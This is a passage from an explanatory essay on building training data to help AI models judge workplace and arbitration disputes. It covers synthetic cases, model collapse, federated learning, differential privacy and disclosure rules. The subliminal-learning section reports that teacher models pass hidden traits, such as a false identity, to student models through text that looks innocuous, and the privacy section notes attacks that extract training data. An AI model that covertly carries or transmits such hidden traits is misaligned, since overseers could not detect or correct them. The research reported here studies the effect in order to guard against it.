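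The test scenarios came from 693 later judgments, but GPT-4o played the clients and did much of the scoring. The results are reasonable evidence that simulation can teach a model to interview a client and draft a document, but poor evidence about fault. The client's story and the lawyer's initial legal analysis came from the same published judgment, so the conversation included the judgment's hindsight. In simulations like these, new information comes from the starting cases and the instructions, while the model supplies the parties' behaviour.

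### Experts write and a model varies

In the third method, people with experience of disputes write a small set of cases, a model produces variations, and the experts decide the answers or check them. Of the three methods, only this one can draw on knowledge of private outcomes without access to confidential files. An HR manager who has handled 300 grievances has seen which remedies lasted. She can't repeat confidential details, and she probably remembers the dramatic cases best, but her experience can still inform her answers.

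The benefit depends on what the experts draw on. For the legal benchmark *PLawBench* (2026), experts built some of the scenarios from judgments and professional reports, which would bring back the selection effects of public cases. The writer's point of view also matters. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) uses a game in which the player handles HR problems. In one scenario, the player must persuade a software engineer to return to the office, though he has a new baby and took the job because it was remote. Whether the employer should break its promise is not part of the task. Training examples built from such a scenario would teach a model how to win compliance, not how to decide what is fair.

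In *PROSE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) created variations of Chinese criminal cases by changing one decisive fact in each so that the charge no longer held. They produced 11,478 pairs covering 261 charges, and criminal-law annotators inspected a sample. A model that follows the evidence should convict in the original case and acquit in the altered one, but models sometimes convict in both.

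Correcting this can also weaken a model's correct judgments. Wang and colleagues reversed roughly 71–83% of the wrongful convictions they tested, depending on the legal issue, by altering one model's internal activity. The same change made the model less sure of the correct convictions in the matching cases. The researchers therefore count both kinds of error and designed a method to limit this side effect. Training a model to be kinder to workers could fail in the same way, by making it uphold bad complaints along with good ones. The test cases were constructed, so the study doesn't show how the corrected models would handle new real cases.

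Letting a model label the variations alone would be risky. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), one small model wrote pairs of replies, one meeting a stated criterion and the other violating it. A second small model changed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Some of the replies may have been badly written, and today's best models would probably do better. Human labels are also affordable. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts wrote answers and scoring criteria for each case, and each expert earned $44.10 to $73.50 per case. At that rate, a thousand cases would cost about $132,000 to $221,000, a small expense for a leading AI company.

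### Why a million disputes can repeat one belief

Suppose a model trained on public cases has learned to write disputes that claimants win 40% of the time. If it writes a million disputes, claimants will win about 400,000 of them, with a margin of error from chance of only a tenth of a percentage point. But this precisely measures only the rate the model learned. If claimants would win 60% of private disputes, the synthetic figure is 20 points too low however many cases the model writes. Telling the model to use 60% helps only if someone already knows that 60% is right.

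Information theory has a general result behind this, the data-processing inequality. Let W stand for the real private outcomes, M for the trained model and S for the disputes it writes. If S depends on W only through M, then:

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; M)

Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Synthetic disputes can't contain more information about private outcomes than the model that wrote them. They may still help a second model use that information better, as a good textbook helps a student without containing new discoveries.

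This limit applies to facts about what happened. Value misgeneralization is partly a different problem, for which an agreed standard can matter more than a record of what employers did. The CoinRun researchers needed no archive to reduce the failure because they already knew that the coin was the goal. If people agree that an employer should act on demeaning but lawful remarks, a developer can invent cases in which the legal answer and the fair one differ, and label them by that standard. Synthetic data can also balance the two parties or add a situation that public cases lack.

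### Model collapse and its reply

Repeated training on synthetic text can also destroy information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) found in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that indiscriminate use of such text caused irreversible defects, which they called model collapse.

A simplified example shows how rare outcomes disappear. Suppose one grievance in 1,000 ends with an apology and a new rota, and each generation of a model learns only from 1,000 cases written by the previous one. The chance that a set contains no such ending is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. A model trained only on such a set will never write that ending, so its successors can't learn it either. Outcomes that public text seldom records would be among the first to disappear.

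Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the danger comes from throwing away the original data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, and each model wrote a new set as large as the original. The models' errors grew from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers kept all the earlier stories and added the new ones.

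A simple statistical model explains the difference. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation i adds only about 1/i² as much, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never reaches 1.65. (The "original" stories were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment is about keeping the first data set, whoever wrote it.)

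Researchers still disagree about how reassuring this is. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports that some researchers argue accumulation only delays collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it, and emphasises keeping enough real data. For private disputes, the disagreement matters less than it seems to, because keeping the original data preserves only what it contains. A model that avoids collapse completely could still wrongly estimate that claimants win 40% of the time.

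More recently, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the use of an outside reviewer, human or machine, who accepts or rejects each synthetic example. The reviewer's decisions bring in new information. In one experiment, a model that started with 500 images of handwritten digits produced much clearer ones after 40 rounds of retraining on accepted images, while a model without the check got much worse. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which the accepted examples trained a model better than a full set written by people.

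But Yi and colleagues also proved, for a simple statistical model, that repeated retraining ends at the reviewer's own belief. Suppose the typical settlement for a type of complaint is £12,000, the AI model's initial estimate is £20,000, and the reviewer thinks £10,000 is normal. Retraining on the settlements that the reviewer accepts lowers the model's estimate past £12,000 towards £10,000. The error falls from £8,000 to £2,000. Stopping earlier would have reduced it further, but nobody would know when to stop without real settlements to compare.

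### What the student inherits from the teacher

A model that writes training data, often called a teacher, can pass on traits that the text does not appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal. By analogy, a teacher that favours employers might pass on that preference through disputes that look balanced.

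Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in the openly available models they tested. It depended on LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model, and disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. In one setting, a student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 13% when there were none, compared with 9% before training.

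However, *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that more data strengthens the effect, and that it can occur between different model families. Researchers told a Qwen teacher that it was GPT and removed every mention of the name from its output. A student built on Google's Gemma, trained on 100,000 examples, then ranked GPT as its most likely identity. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can also pick up related traits, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which traits still transferred after faithful paraphrasing. No known experiment has tested whether a standard of fairness can be transferred this way.

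The visible route probably matters more for disputes, since the teacher model's output determines who wins and what counts as a reasonable offer. The teacher's shortcuts may also spread to the student. *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) found that training a student on a teacher's outputs can increase the student's reliance on misleading cues, and that using a larger teacher doesn't reduce the problem. Using several unrelated teachers would dilute any one model's habits, but not the habits they all learned from the same public text.

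### One grievance in eight versions

Expert-written cases look the most promising of the three. In the warehouse worker's complaint, for example, a union representative and an HR manager write the file together. It contains the worker's account, the supervisor's account, the rota and the employer's policy. Both sides agree that the supervisor made the remarks, which were demeaning but lawful, but they disagree about why he cut her shifts.

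A model then swaps the parties' roles, so that the supervisor files the complaint and accuses her of inventing the retaliation. The events and the evidence don't change, so the findings about what happened shouldn't either, and a model that sides with whoever complains will contradict itself. The retold forum posts tested something similar, but GPT-4o had to invent the other person's story, whereas this file contains both accounts from the start.

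The model also varies the evidence, as Wang and colleagues did in a second set of cases that ranged from the full facts to a bare accusation. Four levels of evidence and two complainants give eight versions.

| Evidence about the shifts | What the experts might decide |
|---|---|
| Only her hours fell, and he texted a colleague that she needed a lesson | He retaliated. Restore her shifts and lost pay, and change her supervisor |
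| Only her hours fell, and he can give no reason | He probably retaliated. Take the same steps |
| Everyone's hours fell by a fifth | He did not retaliate. Deal with the remarks separately |
| Nothing except the two accounts | No finding yet. Check the rota and interview colleagues |

Three people who usually act for workers and three who usually act for employers then label each version independently. If both groups would restore her shifts, the label is fairly safe. If one group would move the supervisor and the other the worker, the training example should keep both answers and the reasons for each. Averaging the answers can produce a wrong label. If one side would award £3,000 for her distress and the other £1,000, the £2,000 average is right only if the first figure is too high by as much as the second is too low.

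Such cases could correct the tendency to treat one side as entirely right, because in the third version she is wrong about the shifts and right about the remarks. They could also correct the tendency to put legal fault first, since the experts recommend action on remarks that broke no law. They would help less with compromise, because experts can say when negotiation makes sense but have to guess what the other side would accept.

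Synthetic disputes would do little to correct errors about the size of remedies. The experts can work out lost pay from the rota, but only the people who handled confidential settlements know what similar workers accepted. Synthetic cases also can't show whether a remedy worked, for instance whether the two people were still working together six months later.

Balancing the cases creates a new problem. The designers wanted variety, so the supervisor retaliated, or probably did, in half of the versions. A model trained on thousands of such sets could learn to expect half of all retaliation complaints to be true. Nothing in the synthetic data would reveal the mistake, but a random sample of real grievance files could.

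## Can models learn from private records that stay private?

Employers, insurers and arbitration providers hold the real files that could reveal such a mistake, and most can't or won't hand them over. Federated learning would let each holder train a copy of the model on its own computers and share the resulting changes to the model, but not the records. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect a result, can then restrict what those changes reveal about the records. Researchers have made both techniques work on legal text, though the "private" data in the legal experiments described below were mostly public judgments.

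### Averaging models instead of pooling files

In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated learning to improve mobile phone features such as text prediction without collecting what people type. They argued that public text was a poor substitute because people write chat messages differently from Wikipedia articles. Much the same argument supports using private awards alongside public judgments.

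Their algorithm, federated averaging, repeats four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to the participants.
2. Each participant trains its copy on its own records.
3. Each participant returns its changed copy.
4. The server averages the copies, weighting each by its owner's share of all the records, and the next round starts from that average.

If w_k stands for the adjustable numbers in participant k's copy, n_k for the number of its records and n for the total, the new model is:

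w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Suppose three arbitration providers hold 1,500, 300 and 200 awards, so their weights are 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10. If one of the model's numbers ends the round at 2 in the largest provider's copy, 4 in the second largest's and 5 in the smallest's, the new value is 1.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2.6. The largest provider counts three times as much as the other two together. This weighting makes sense if the aim is to fit the typical award across the three archives, but not if the small archives hold the kinds of dispute that public text lacks. The organisers could instead weight the providers equally, which would make the new value 3.67. Each award in the smallest archive would then count 7.5 times as much as one in the largest.

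Averaging can fail even when every participant has learned its own cases perfectly. For example, if a tiny model multiplies two learned numbers and the right answer is 4, one provider's copy might learn 1 × 4 and another's 4 × 1. The averaged model would then multiply 2.5 × 2.5 and output 6.25. McMahan and colleagues saw this kind of failure when they averaged two networks for reading handwritten digits that had started from different random numbers. When both started from the same numbers, the average did better than either network, which is a good reason for the server to send everyone the same model at the start of each round.

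The copies diverge again during step 2 because the participants have different caseloads. A provider with mostly late-payment claims will adjust the model towards contract deadlines, while an employer with mostly harassment complaints will adjust the same numbers differently. The copies can drift further apart if participants train them more between rounds, but training them less means that participants need more rounds and have to send more data back and forth.

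### Chinese courts as stand-ins

The most informative legal test is *FedLegal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023). It split anonymised judgments that China's Supreme Court had published by the court's city or by type of case, and treated each group as a separate institution's secret archive. The table compares an institution training alone, federated averaging, and one model trained on all the judgments. The tasks use different measures, so scores are comparable only within a row.

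| Task | Simulated institutions | Alone | Federated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the type of civil case | 36 | 61.5 | 81.6 | 86.7 |
| Predict the length of a criminal sentence | 24 | 52.7 | 65.0 | 75.7 |
| Find details such as the sum stolen | 10 | 67.6 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
| Identify and classify the two sides' arguments | 15 | 16.2 | 35.5 | 79.6 |

Federated training beat training alone on every task and nearly matched pooling the data on one. It did worst on the arguments, the task most like understanding a dispute. In that task, each simulated institution handled a different type of case and had only about 200 training examples.

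The scores in the first row understate the effect of federated training on rare types of case, because they count every case equally and so mostly reflect common types. On Macro-F1, which gives rare types the same weight as common ones, the federated model scored 19.3, about half the pooled model's 39.9. The gap in the first row was only about 5 points. If the same happened with remedies, a federated model would learn common ones such as a payment well, but do badly on rare ones such as a new rota.

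The benchmark also suggests that small archives gain most from joining, while large specialised ones may lose. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on each institution's own cases. On arguments, models trained by one institution alone scored 60.4, and the federated model only 45.9. On naming the type of case, the scores were almost equal (88.0 alone, 87.5 federated). But when the researchers cut the local data to a tenth, training alone scored 44.4 and the federated model 72.4. In the example of the three providers, the one with three-quarters of the weight has the least reason to join. A variant that also keeps a personal model for each institution scored 66.2 on local arguments, so a large provider could join and still keep a model suited to its own cases.

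In *FedJudge*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a Chinese language model write legal text rather than label it. They simulated a court with 47,303 training examples, a legal advice service with 13,000 and a source of legal reasoning exercises with 6,000. Their weights were therefore about 0.71, 0.20 and 0.09. The court's examples came from an existing research dataset, and ChatGPT wrote the training answers for the other two.

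When asked to write a court's reasoning from the facts, the federated models scored 71.4 and 72.4 on a measure of word overlap with the real text. The model trained on pooled data scored 67.6, and one trained only on the court's data scored 74.1, so the court would again have done better alone. On legal advice, the federated models scored slightly higher than both alternatives. However, a model can score well on word overlap by sounding like a judge, so these scores are weak evidence of whether it assigned fault correctly.

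Newer legal work still relies on shared datasets. An example project from the software company Flower takes all five of its legal "silos" from one downloadable dataset. Each silo is a different task, such as spotting unfair terms of service, and none contains workplace grievances. *A Survey on Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) points to existing benchmarks for testing federated models on law, such as LexGLUE, which includes case classification and questions about contracts.

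Results from other fields look better. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026), from the vendor Sherpa.ai, reports that federated fine-tuning came close to pooled training on medical and financial questions and beat training at a single institution. But its institutions were simulated too, by splitting the data artificially. In most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, artificial splits were easier than real differences between courts. On sentence length, for example, the federated model scored about 73 with artificial splits and 65 with real ones.

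Real holders of secret data can organise such a project. *From Pilots to Production* (2026) lists a language-model training run across three laboratories of the US National Nuclear Security Administration. No known project has trained a model this way on arbitration awards, settlements or grievance files.

### Modules that owners can withdraw

Federated averaging requires all participants to train in step, and it blends their contributions so that none can be removed later. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a model that avoids both problems. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router picks which ones process each word or piece of a word.

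The organisers first train an ordinary model on public text and give it to every data owner. Each owner adds a second block beside the public one in each layer, then trains only the new blocks and its router entry on its own records. The router entry starts as a numerical summary of the owner's documents. Because the public model stays fixed, all the owners' blocks learn to work alongside the same public blocks, which helps them work together later even though no owner has seen another's data. The organisers combine the owners' blocks by putting them side by side and stacking the router entries. They can remove an owner by deleting its blocks and its entry.

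Shi and colleagues combined a public model with seven modules trained on material such as news, computer code and Reddit posts. Across 31 tasks, the average score rose from 42.4 to 52.4, or about 24%. The paper's abstract gives 41%, which must come from a different calculation. In a smaller test with four sets of data, the combined model scored 47.8, compared with 51.5 for a model trained on all the data without restrictions. When the researchers removed the news module, the model got worse at writing news and barely changed on other tasks. The "closed" data were largely simulated from public sources, and no module was trained specifically on law.

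The approach appeals to arbitration providers because each could train a module when it was ready and withdraw it if the provider's rules or its parties' wishes changed. Researchers could also give the same disputes to a model with a module of grievance files switched on and then off. Comparing those two versions with a third, whose module was trained on an equal amount of public text about disputes, would be an easy way to run the missing experiment on whether private records change a model's judgments.

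The router creates a new risk, though, because it selects experts partly by how closely the text resembles each owner's documents. It might favour an employer's module if the warehouse worker describes her complaint in the language of an HR policy, or one from a workers' advice service if she uses everyday words. Her vocabulary could then change the standard of fairness applied to her complaint. Nobody appears to have tested whether this happens.

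The small size of most archives is a more immediate obstacle. Each owner in the FlexOlmo experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. If an award runs to 10,000 words, an archive of 1,500 awards, about the size of the one behind the AI Arbitrator, holds roughly 20 million tokens, 2,500 times fewer. Smaller modules might suit such archives better. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) compressed six of FlexOlmo's trained modules. The whole model shrank from 33 billion parameters to 11 billion, and its average score rose from 45.5 to 47.2. Reasoning tasks needed larger modules than knowledge tasks. The original modules had already been trained on plenty of text, so the result doesn't show that a small archive is enough to train a module. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), this work is part of a Danish project to build models with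 hospitals, public bodies and companies that can't share their data.

Separate modules may also suit knowledge better than values. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, extended the approach to the later stages of training, which shape how a model behaves. They found that keeping the shared parts fixed, as FlexOlmo does, made the results much worse. They suggest that knowledge fits into the separate modules, while new behaviour also requires changes elsewhere in the model. So they let the shared parts change in the later stages and averaged them afterwards.

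The combined model scored 49.1 overall, close to the 50.5 of a model retrained on everything. It scored 94.0 on safety tests, compared with 94.6 for the safety-trained module alone, so merging preserved at least one kind of behaviour. But the router had to train on a sample of every module's data, which private owners might refuse to supply. And if an owner withdrew its module, some of the module's influence would probably remain in the averaged parts.

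In *DistMoE*, Singha, Biondi and colleagues (2026) avoid pooling examples for the router. In their model for images and text, each owner adjusts its module against the shared public block using only its own data and some public data. They caution that this keeps the data where they are but doesn't formally guarantee privacy, and that excluding a module only disables its influence while the model is running. Anyone who kept a copy of the module would still have whatever it had memorised.

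### What leaks, and what differential privacy promises

A file's contents can leak even if the file stays on the employer's computers. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker could partly reconstruct private text from the updates participants send. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) reports that in federated training on Chinese legal data, one participant may recover personal details from another's records. *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* reports that attackers can also extract training data from the finished shared model.

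Modules can also leak their training data. Shi and colleagues sampled 10,000 documents from one module's training data, and the combined model could reproduce 0.7% of them almost exactly, compared with 0.1% for a model that had never seen them. At that rate, a module trained on 1,500 awards would expose about ten. Repetition increases the risk. When the researchers deliberately trained a model on a small dataset 100 times over, it reproduced 60% of the documents. An owner that repeated a small archive many times to make up for its size could also expose more of it. For private or sensitive records, Shi and colleagues recommend training with differential privacy.

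Let D and D′ be two archives that differ in only one record, and let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training a model. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. At ε = 1, changing one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. If training without the warehouse worker's file had a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that repeats a certain sentence, training with it would have a chance of at most 2.7 in a million. At ε = 5, the maximum factor is about 148. Methods for training language models usually add a very small number, δ (delta), to the maximum probability, which roughly means there is a tiny chance that the limit fails.

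The guarantee doesn't prevent people from drawing conclusions from general patterns. If the archive shows that workers at one warehouse nearly always accept £6,000, anyone who knows she settled can guess what she received, whether or not her own file was in the archive.

### Why small archives pay more

To achieve the guarantee, developers limit how much any one record can affect the result, then add random noise to hide the effect that remains. Suppose a provider wants to publish the average payout in its awards and counts every payout above £100,000 as £100,000. One record can then change the total by at most £100,000. At ε = 1, a standard method adds noise of about that size to the total, which shifts the average by about £67 if there are 1,500 awards and about £500 if there are 200.

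Training a language model means estimating millions of numbers instead of one, over many steps, and every step uses up some of the same ε. The noise therefore matters far more than it does for a single estimate, and a small archive has fewer records to spread it over. *Privacy-Preserving Models for Legal Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that a BERT model pretrained on about 13 gigabytes of legal text at ε = 5 did up to 2% better than ordinary baselines on a test of identifying what a cited case decided. An archive of 1,500 awards would probably hold around a tenth of a gigabyte.

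Noise also interferes most with learning about rare outcomes. If only one grievance in the archive ended with an apology and a new rota, differential privacy is designed to stop the model from depending on that file. Such outcomes are among the main reasons for wanting private records, so stronger privacy makes the records less useful. The only real remedy is to collect enough similar files that the model can learn the pattern without depending on any one of them.

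Keeping a count private takes much less noise than keeping training private. Suppose a developer sent a finished model to several employers, who ran it on 400 closed grievances and counted how often its recommendation matched the actual decision. At ε = 1, the total would need noise of only about one case, or a quarter of a percentage point, which is far smaller than the sampling error of about five points. Archives too small for private training could therefore still help to test a model. The test would measure agreement with employers, though, so experts would still have to read the files to judge whether the recommendations were fair.

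### A document, a dispute or a person

The developer decides what counts as a "record" in the definition, and that choice affects how much the guarantee protects. The warehouse worker's dispute might produce a complaint, interview notes, an outcome letter, an appeal and a settlement. If the guarantee covers single documents at ε = 1, the limit for all five together is e^5, or about 148, instead of e, or about 2.7. A promise to protect "each record" could therefore leave her dispute much less protected than she would expect.

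Treating the whole dispute as one record protects her but not her supervisor, who may appear in several complaints. To protect him, the developer would have to find every file that mentions him and limit their combined influence.

Companies that appear in many disputes make it even harder to choose what to protect. A large employer might appear in 200 awards, and a limit of e^200 is too loose to protect it. If the developer protected each employer as a unit, the model could learn very little from any one company's cases. If the developer protected only individual disputes, the model could learn how generously a named company usually settles. Some companies would object to that, although their opponents would find it useful. The companies usually hold the files, so they may be the ones who decide.

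### Private synthetic text

A holder could train a model with differential privacy, have it write synthetic disputes, and release those instead of the model. Anything computed from a differentially private result without going back to the records keeps the same privacy guarantee, so the holder could publish any number of these disputes without weakening it.

Unlike synthetic disputes written without private records, those generated from the records can carry new information about how private cases end. Outsiders can also read them, which is an advantage over updates and modules. A union could look through 500 of the disputes and notice that the worker nearly always loses. It couldn't tell from the text alone whether workers really lose that often, whether the holder left out cases that workers won, or whether the noise distorted the pattern. Readers may also mistake the disputes, which will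 contain invented details, for redacted files.

A developer also has to decide how much of the training to protect. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model, used differential privacy throughout pretraining. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way. Many developers would instead start with an ordinary model and protect only the fine-tuning data, which the VaultGemma team warns can create a false sense of security. If the warehouse worker had also posted her story on a public forum, a model pretrained on that post could still repeat it, even if the developer used differential privacy when fine-tuning on her grievance file.

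### What stays missing

All of these methods use only the records of those who agree to take part, which adds another selection effect. The most likely participants are large organisations with digital files, technical staff and little fear of what the files show. A small firm that settles complaints in a conversation has no records to train on. If twenty large employers joined, a model trained on their records could describe grievances at those firms very accurately and still give misleading answers to a worker in a restaurant kitchen.

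Participation also raises the question of consent. *Technical and Legal Aspects of Federated Learning in Bioinformatics* (2025) describes a cautious view in biomedical research that federated learning needs the same data protection as ordinary data sharing. In many countries patients can withdraw their consent, which may mean removing their records from future analyses. If workers had the same right, removing one worker's file would mean retraining the employer's module without it, although deleting the whole module would be easy.

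Training also cannot recover reasons that nobody wrote down, such as why two parties settled, or why a manager made a decision when the outcome letter gives a different reason.

Private training preserves any bias in the decisions themselves. A commentary on the AI Arbitrator in Mealey's International Arbitration Report (2025) argues that past awards carry historical human biases into the system and may entrench them. Unions and advice services hold files on some of the same disputes that give the worker's version in more detail, so adding those files would help more than adding records from another employer with similar habits.

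Bias is also harder to find when nobody outside can read the records. A researcher who downloads tribunal judgments can discover that the label "loss" includes claims that settled, as Watson and colleagues' definitions made clear. A developer who receives only updates can't check what a label means or which cases the holder left out. Zhang and colleagues did not test for sabotage because they thought official courts were unlikely to attempt it. But an insurer has money at stake, and it could leave out the claims it had paid most generously without falsifying anything, and its update would look normal.

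An independent auditor could visit each holder, draw 100 cases at random from its full case list and check whether the training set has the same mix of cases. This should be straightforward for arbitration awards, because the provider numbers every case. An employer may have no complete list, especially of complaints that a manager settled informally.

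## Would disclosure rules produce better training data?

A disclosure rule is a legal or contractual duty to publish or file information about disputes, or a rule that voids promises to keep them confidential. For example, a law could require every employer to keep a complete list of complaints, or go further and open some of the files. Legislators and regulators wrote the existing rules to expose unfair arbitration, harassment or arbitrary moderation, so any training data they produce is a by-product.

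To learn how someone judged a dispute, a model needs the facts, the reasons and the remedy. If the warehouse worker's employer had to publish only one line about her case, such as "complaint partly upheld, supervisor moved", a model could learn that employers sometimes move supervisors, but not what the supervisor had done or why HR moved him instead of giving him a warning.

Existing rules release very different kinds of information. California makes arbitration companies publish statistics about their cases. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, publishes the awards from its arbitrations between firms and their customers. United Nations transparency rules from 2014 open some investor-state cases to the public, and the American Arbitration Association may publish redacted employment awards. Britain and the United States have restricted the use of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs),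 which are contracts or clauses that require silence. The EU collects online platforms' reasons for removing posts.

| Rule | Facts | Reasons | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's arbitration reports | Type of dispute and the business's name, but not what happened | No | Sums awarded, but not settlement terms |
| FINRA awards | A short summary of the claims | Only if the parties jointly ask for them | Yes |
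| UN investor-state rules | Yes, including the parties' written arguments | Yes | Yes |
| Redacted employment awards | Yes, apart from what the redaction removes | Usually | Yes |
| Limits on NDAs | Whatever one person chooses to tell | Only if that person knows them | Sometimes |
| EU moderation database | A category and a brief description | Yes, but often vague | Yes |

Only the investor-state rules reliably release all three, and those disputes are the least like hers.

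### Outcome statistics from California

According to Justia's *2015 California Code* (2015), section 1281.96 of California's Code of Civil Procedure requires private companies that administer consumer arbitrations to publish a report at least quarterly, with an entry for each case from the previous five years. Each entry now includes the business's name, the nature of the dispute, who won, how often the business has been in arbitration, and the arbitrator's name, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025). The companies must also report their arbitrators' ethnicity, gender and other characteristics, but only as totals, so a researcher can't connect an arbitrator's background with a particular result.

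The large providers publish case information. JAMS's *Consumer Case Information* page links to a spreadsheet that the company updates every quarter. CPR, a smaller provider, compiles its spreadsheet from its case database and other internal records. A reader with only the spreadsheet can't easily tell whether the provider left out a case.

Rows in these spreadsheets are almost useless as training text but much more useful for finding out what other training text lacks. Applying Heckman's correction for selection requires a list of the private cases and a few facts about each, which is roughly what California makes providers disclose. Suppose a provider lists 2,000 employment cases, 180 of which ended in an award, and publishes 60 of the awards. The list would show whether employers won more often in the published awards than in the other 120, and whether a few large companies account for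 most of them. It would reveal much less about the settled cases, because their rows omit the settlement terms.

Legislators also designed the reports for people currently choosing an arbitration provider, and cases drop out after five years. That would have been a serious obstacle for *Collective Preclusion and Inaccessible Arbitration* (Resnik, Garlock and Wang 2020), which covers claims filed from 2009 to 2019. The project created a public archive of the data, so later researchers don't depend on what the providers still display.

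They found that about 90 people a year filed an arbitration claim against the phone company AT&T between 2009 and 2019. AT&T persuaded the US Supreme Court to enforce its ban on collective claims. It had between 85 and 165 million wireless customers over that period, so roughly one in a million filed a claim each year.

Resnik and colleagues conclude that consumers hardly use individual arbitration. The statistics can't show how many customers had a complaint worth pursuing. Some presumably got a refund by phone, and others never noticed that they had overpaid. Even publishing every award against AT&T would add only a few dozen decisions a year to a model's training data, because a disclosure rule can't release disputes that nobody took to arbitration.

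Contracts can also restrict disclosure. In 2019 American Express told its cardholders that neither side could reveal the content or outcome of an arbitration, except to government authorities or where the law required it. American courts disagree about such clauses. In 2005 a federal appeals court accepted one in an employment contract, reasoning that both sides might well prefer confidentiality. In 2008 Washington's Supreme Court refused to enforce one of AT&T's because it favoured the company, which learns from every case, over customers, who each see only one.

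Another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, struck down an AT&T confidentiality clause in 2003 but reconsidered its approach in 2017, after a California court had upheld a similar restriction. The state, the year and the wording of the clause can therefore all affect what a claimant may reveal. Even if disputes were the same everywhere, online accounts of arbitration would over-represent places where courts reject such clauses.

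### What published awards revealed about arbitrators

Researchers can use FINRA's awards to test whether individual arbitrators favour one side, which they can't do with totals. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (2018), the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied about 9,000 securities arbitrations. Each side receives the same randomly generated list of possible arbitrators, strikes out some names and ranks the rest. The researchers found that some arbitrators consistently favoured the industry and others consumers. Those who favoured the industry were about 40% more likely to be selected.

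Brokerage firms have usually dealt with many arbitrators before, whereas most customers have dealt with none. Egan, Matvos and Seru argue that firms use this knowledge when they strike and rank names, and that this gives arbitrators who want work a reason to favour the industry. Because the lists are random, the pattern of selection is better evidence for this than a comparison of win rates. Settling their weakest cases would change which of the firms' disputes reached an award, but it wouldn't explain why the parties kept choosing one type of arbitrator from a random list.

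The finding matters for training because the arbitrators whom parties choose most often write more of the awards in an archive. Suppose one arbitrator who usually sides with firms has written 40 awards, and another who usually sides with customers has written 10. A model trained on all 50 would get four times as many examples from the first arbitrator as from the second. Because FINRA publishes the arbitrators' names, a developer could correct this by counting each of the second arbitrator's awards four times. If an institution removed the names to protect privacy, the developer couldn't make the correction or even discover that it was needed.

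FINRA's awards are much weaker as examples of reasoning, since most don't explain the result. A model could learn from them what customers asked for and what they got, but it would have to guess why.

### A right to speak

Rules that void promises of silence don't require anyone to publish anything. The US Speak Out Act of 2022 makes NDAs unenforceable in disputes over sexual harassment or assault, but only if the person signed before the dispute arose. The act doesn't void promises of silence made in a later settlement, which are what keep most settled disputes private.

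Britain's new rule goes further than this. The Employment Rights Act 2025, passed in December 2025, added section 202A to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Dearden told Parliament in *Employment Rights Act 2025* (2026) that the section covers both employment contracts and settlement agreements. The UK government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements* factsheet explains that a clause will be void if it stops a worker from speaking about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. The part about the employer's response could be valuable because a worker could describe what HR investigated and what it decided.

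Dearden, a business minister, opened a consultation on the details in April 2026 and expected the regulations to take effect in 2027. The consultation closed on 8 July. On 24 November the government brought the start date forward to January, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (2026). The announcement doesn't set out the exceptions. In October, *What’s in the Employment Rights Act?* (2026), a guide by the law firm Lewis Silkin, still described them as proposals.

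The rule applies only to new agreements, so decades of earlier settlements will stay confidential. It also depends on the Equality Act's definitions of harassment and discrimination. The warehouse worker could probably describe her supervisor's remarks after settling if they were about her sex, but an NDA could still bind her if they were merely demeaning or if the dispute was only about pay. The new accounts will therefore over-represent discrimination and harassment, although discrimination claims are also the ones that rarely reach a tribunal hearing.

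The equalities minister, Bridget Phillipson, acknowledged that the rule leaves out freelancers and fans (Jones, 2026, *Young women should not meet adults alone at work, says Phillipson*). The government plans to set out how it will extend the ban next year.

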